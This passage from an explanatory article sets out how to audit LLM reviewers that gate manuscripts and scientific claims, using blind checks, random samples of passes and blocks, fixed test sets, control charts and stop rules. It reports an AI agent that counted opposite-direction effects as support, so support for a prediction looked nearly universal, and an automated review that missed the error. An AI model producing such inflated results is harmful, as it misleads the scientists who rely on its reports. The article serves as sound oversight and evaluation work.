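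This result is less reassuring than it looks, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. An AI-text detector classified 48% of their group's reviews as human-written, compared with 35% in the other group, a difference of 13 percentage points. If LLMs affected scores only in the reviews that make up this difference, a half-point shift in each would move the group's average by about 0.06, which is within the interval.

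Anchoring also makes several human reviewers less useful than they seem. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, model a journal whose reviewers all read the same AI report, and treat anchoring as a correlation between the reviewers' errors. With m equally accurate reviewers and an error correlation of r, the average of their scores is as precise as one from this many independent reviewers:

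m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones. Bhargava and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a journal's records or a pilot. A pilot that hides the AI report from a random half of the reviewers would be better, because ordinary records can't show how much the same reviewers would have disagreed without seeing it.

### An audit with 96% agreement

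Brain Researcher is a system that helps AI agents analyse brain-imaging data and decides whether to authorise the resulting claims. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the LLM judges that scored the system's benchmarks. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared methods for correcting pass rates.) Chen, Lu and colleagues checked a random 20% of the verdicts by hand, confirmed 261 of 272 (96%), and report a kappa of 0.94.

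Whoever did the human check had probably seen the automated verdicts. Chen and colleagues write that they judged each item "against the recorded automated verdict", and their results table sorts the items into "confirmed" and "to review". They state that the LLM judges did not know which system had produced each answer, but say nothing similar about the human check.

If so, the 96% shows how often a person found the verdict acceptable, which may be higher than how often that person would have reached it alone. Suppose a checker who couldn't see the verdicts would disagree with 20% of them, but one who could see them would accept four out of five of those. The audit would then record 4% disagreement, as the real one did. The LLM judges agreed with each other much less than the human checker agreed with them. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a kappa of 0.48 on whether a source supported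 a claim. This suggests that many items were open to interpretation, and a visible verdict is likely to influence a checker most on such items.

In nine of the 11 disagreements, the judge had called a source unrelated when it arguably gave partial support. Correcting those nine would not change the results, because the benchmark gives no credit for partial support. They therefore don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the judges' strictness made the benchmark results conservative. Only one disagreement would change a score, and there the judge had given full credit for partial support. One such error in 272 is a good result if the check was blind. Audits of a gate should separately count the errors that move an item across the pass line.

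The audit covered benchmark scores but not the system's decisions about scientific claims, one of which was wrong. A collaborator had predicted that schizophrenia would affect connections between certain brain networks more than connections within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the analysis and counted every statistically significant result as support, even when the direction of the effect was the opposite of the one predicted, so support looked nearly universal. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code and outputs. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the prediction.

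### What passed manuscripts cannot reveal

Audits often cover only the work that passed, because that is the work people use. In the 100-manuscript example, experts who checked all 50 passed manuscripts would find 32 sound and 18 unsound. They would know that 64% of the passed work deserved to pass, but they could not calculate either error rate. Both rates depend on how many of the 50 blocked manuscripts were sound, and the experts did not check those.

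Suppose the experts also check a random 25 of the 50 blocked manuscripts and find that 4 are sound. Because they checked half, they double that count and estimate that 8 of the 50 were sound.

| | From the passed manuscripts alone | With 25 random blocked manuscripts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passed work that is sound | 64% | 64% |
| Share of incoming work that is sound | 32–82% | 40% (36–47%) |
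| False pass rate | 26–100% | 30% (28–34%) |
| False block rate | 0–61% | 20% (11–32%) |

The sample has to be random. Manuscripts whose authors appeal are more likely to be sound than the rest, so counting appeals twice would exaggerate the number of false blocks.

The same problem can make a poor reviewer look perfect. *BrainTRACE* (2026) tested an LLM judge that looks for critical errors in AI reasoning about brain scans. Two neuroradiologists graded the same 60 reasoning steps without seeing each other's grades or the judge's output. The published rates imply that the judge flagged 15 steps and that both experts graded all 15 as critical errors. But the judge missed 16 of the 31 critical errors one expert found, and 13 of the 28 the other found. Someone who checked only the flagged steps would have found nothing wrong with the judge.

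### Step 1: Judge before seeing the verdict

A sound audit starts with people who judge a manuscript without knowing what the LLM reviewer decided. The software should mix passed and blocked manuscripts and remove the reviewer's scores, comments and any other sign of its decision. Each checker records a judgement, and the software then locks it.

After recording a blind judgement, the checker can see the LLM reviewer's verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a text-labelling project that worked in this order, and the LLM correctly labelled some examples that people had overlooked. Blind human judgements can be wrong too, so the reviewer's objections are worth reading at this stage. If the checker and the LLM still disagree, another expert can compare their opinions without knowing which came from the LLM. Keeping the checker's judgements from before and after seeing the verdict also provides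 the data to measure anchoring.

### Step 2: Sample both passes and blocks

Each gate needs its own sample, because a reviewer that checks numbers well may be bad at judging methods. *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (2026) did this for a system that analyses brain images. It drew 160 cases separately at each checkpoint, and three people rated them independently.

A small sample can contain no errors even when the reviewer is passing unsound manuscripts. If 5% of passed manuscripts are unsound, the probability that 60 random checks find none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. After 60 clean checks, the operators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true share is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks approximates this upper limit.

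| Random checks, no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

One error in 60 checks raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

The meaning of the 5% limit depends on how the 60 manuscripts were chosen. If they were all manuscripts the gate had passed, it limits the share of passed work that is unsound. Putting the same limit on the false pass rate, the share of unsound manuscripts that the gate passes, would require 60 unsound manuscripts, all of them blocked. The two rates can differ greatly when most incoming work is sound. If only 3% of manuscripts are unsound, a gate that passes everything has a false pass rate of 100%, but there is a 16% chance that a check of 60 passed manuscripts would find none unsound.

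Blind checking takes a long time for whole manuscripts. At three hours each, 60 passes and 60 blocks would take 360 hours. Short items are much quicker, and the neuroradiologists in *BrainTRACE* each needed only about an hour for their 60 steps. A gate that authorises single claims is therefore easier to audit than one that judges whole manuscripts.

### Step 3: Rerun a fixed test set after every change

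A fixed test set shows within hours whether an update has broken the reviewer, while random samples take longer to build up. The set contains manuscripts with planted errors, and sound ones as controls. Operators rerun it whenever the model, the prompt or a setting changes. They should also run it on a schedule, since a provider may change a hosted model without an obvious announcement.

For manuscript reviewers, the evidence that such changes matter is mostly indirect and comes from giving different models the same work. In the Brain Researcher benchmark, three LLM judges decided how many claims had a source that fully supported them:

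| Judge | Answers written with Brain Researcher | Answers written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 4% |

A gate that switched from Claude to GPT-5.5 would authorise about 40% more claims of the kind in the middle column and about half as many of the kind in the last column. So a single correction may not work for every kind of claim when the model changes, and the test set has to resemble the work the gate receives.

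Apparent drift can also come from a change in the format of the model's output rather than in its judgement. The benchmark's software rejected the format of Gemini's verdicts on about 30% of the items, so Gemini seemed at first to have left them unjudged. Chen and colleagues later recovered the verdicts. At a gate, the software should count unreadable verdicts separately and send those manuscripts to a person, because counting them as blocks would make the model look suddenly stricter.

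Comparing the two versions' results item by item makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the old version missed 18 of 60 planted errors (30%) and the new one misses 26 (43%). If only the percentages are compared, the difference could be due to chance. But if the new version misses 9 errors the old one caught and catches 1 the old one missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

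Brain Researcher has a test set of 60 short cases with expected verdicts. Its review layer accepted none of the 16 invalid analyses and blocked none of the 5 valid ones. With so few cases, the true error rates could still be as high as 19% for invalid analyses and 45% for valid ones. Seven verdicts differed from the expected one, all of them mix-ups between "block" and "warn". An invalid analysis that gets only a warning counts as a false pass if the gate lets work with warnings continue.

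Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they assembled the set after finding the schizophrenia error and adding a check for it, so the results don't show that the earlier version would have caught that error. A test set mostly contains kinds of failure that someone has already thought of. Its operators should add each new failure they find, but keep the original items as a separate group so that results stay comparable. They should also keep the set private and never use it to train or revise the writing system.

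### Step 4: Plot the results on a control chart

Factories monitor production with control charts, which show whether a new result is outside the range that chance would normally produce. Each chart has a line at the normal average and limits three standard deviations above and below it.

Suppose 5% of the manuscripts a gate passes are normally unsound, and experts check 60 random passes a month. They would expect to find 3 unsound ones, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 1.7. An upper limit three standard deviations above the expected count is 3 + 3 × 1.7, or about 8.1, so 9 or more unsound manuscripts would trigger an alarm. If the true share were still 5%, this would happen in about 0.3% of months. If it jumped to 15%, the monthly check would trigger an alarm about 56% of the time, with a 91% chance of at least one alarm within three months.

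Slow drift may never cross the limit, so the operators should also investigate long runs of results on the bad side of the average. Without drift, the chance that a given set of eight consecutive results would all fall on that side is less than 1 in 256.

The fixed test set needs tighter limits because its items never change, so its results vary less than they would with a new random sample each time. If the reviewer normally misses 18 of 60 planted errors, the formula above puts the upper limit at about 28.6. But if repeated runs of the unchanged reviewer have a standard deviation of only 2, the limit should be 24, which is three standard deviations above 18. An update that raised the misses to 26 would then set off an alarm, but it would not under the formula's limit.

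The pass rate is also worth plotting because it needs no expert labels. It can change because either the reviewer or the manuscripts have changed. If it jumps but the fixed test set still gives the same result, the manuscripts are the likelier cause, and the next random sample should show whether the error rates have also changed.

### Step 5: Write down when the gate stops

The operators should decide in advance what will suspend the gate, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result when manuscripts are waiting. For the gate above, the rule might be:

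- Stop automatic decisions if experts find 9 or more unsound manuscripts among 60 passes.
- Stop if the reviewer misses more than 24 of the 60 planted errors.
- Stop if the log shows a model or prompt that has not been through the fixed test set.

The last condition would have helped in the schizophrenia case, where a different agent took over without a warning. Chen and colleagues have since added a warning and a check that the direction of a result matches the hypothesis.

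The gate also needs a rule for false blocks, because operators could otherwise meet all three conditions by blocking everything. While the gate is suspended, people make the decisions, and someone rechecks the verdicts issued since the last good test. A named person decides when to restart the gate, after a new test on manuscripts that nobody used to fix the problem.

### Which remedy fits which failure?

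An alarm shows that something is wrong, but the right response depends on the cause.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the scores | Scores that are too high, too low or overconfident | Poor ranking of sound and unsound work |
| Move the threshold | Too many errors of one kind | Both kinds of error at once |
| Combine model families | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that the models share |
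| Refer uncertain cases to a person | Mistakes on work that the reviewer scores as doubtful | Confident mistakes |
| Remove the reviewer's authority | Automatic passes and blocks | The reviewer's influence on people who read its verdict |

The false claim that the flood model found 91% of flooded pixels across all rivers needs a different repair from these. The prompt left out the names of the rivers, so the operators need to fix the prompt.

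Baumann and colleagues report results that show the limits of the first three remedies. GPT's reviews gave papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude's gave 6.1, while human reviews averaged 4.3. Subtracting 3.0 points from GPT's scores and 1.8 from Claude's would remove that inflation. But the AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, and neither the subtraction nor a new threshold would improve that.

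Averaging more models would help only slightly, because the AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. If every model had that correlation with the others and a correlation of 0.15 with human scores, the average of two models would have a correlation of 0.17 with human scores. As more models were added, the correlation would approach 0.15 / √0.49, or 0.21.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

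Referral can remove many errors without requiring a person to read everything. In the 100-manuscript example, the gate could automatically pass the 20 manuscripts marked 90, block the 20 marked 30, and send the 60 in between to a person:

| | Unsound passed | Sound blocked | Manuscripts a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides everything | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Referral, person always right | 2 | 2 | 60 |
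| Referral, person wrong 15% of the time | 8 | 5 | 60 |

The remaining errors in the middle row are confident mistakes, which the gate never refers to a person. An overconfident LLM reviewer makes more of them, and a change that makes it more confident will reduce both the person's workload and the protection that referral provides. The random samples therefore have to include manuscripts that the gate decided automatically. The person should also judge referred manuscripts without seeing the LLM reviewer's verdict, which may otherwise influence their judgement in the cases where it is least reliable.

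Selective referral can come with a statistical guarantee, such as 95% confidence that no more than 5% of automatically passed manuscripts are unsound. The operators pick a cutoff, have experts label a random sample of manuscripts above it, and calculate the highest unsound share consistent with the sample at that confidence level. In the example, 2 of the 20 manuscripts marked 90 were unsound, so the true share could be as high as 28% and the cutoff fails. The smallest sample that could pass is 59 manuscripts, with none unsound. If the operators try five cutoffs and want the freedom to use any that passes, they should test each at 99% confidence, which raises the minimum sample for each cutoff from 59 to 90.

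The guarantee applies only while the reviewer stays the same and new manuscripts resemble the labelled ones, so a model update can void it. It also covers only the average across all automatic passes, so the share of wrong passes could be 2% for flood papers and 20% for papers on a rarer topic. If no cutoff meets the target, the gate has to refer every manuscript and saves no work.

Removing the reviewer's authority is a sensible first response to an alarm because it is the only remedy in the table that works when the cause of the fault is unknown. But if the owner reads the reviewer's verdict before deciding, they can still adopt a wrong verdict as their own. To avoid this, the system can keep running the reviewer but hide its verdicts until the owner has decided. Each decision then adds a blind comparison between owner and reviewer, which the operators can use to find the fault and test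 whether a repair has worked.
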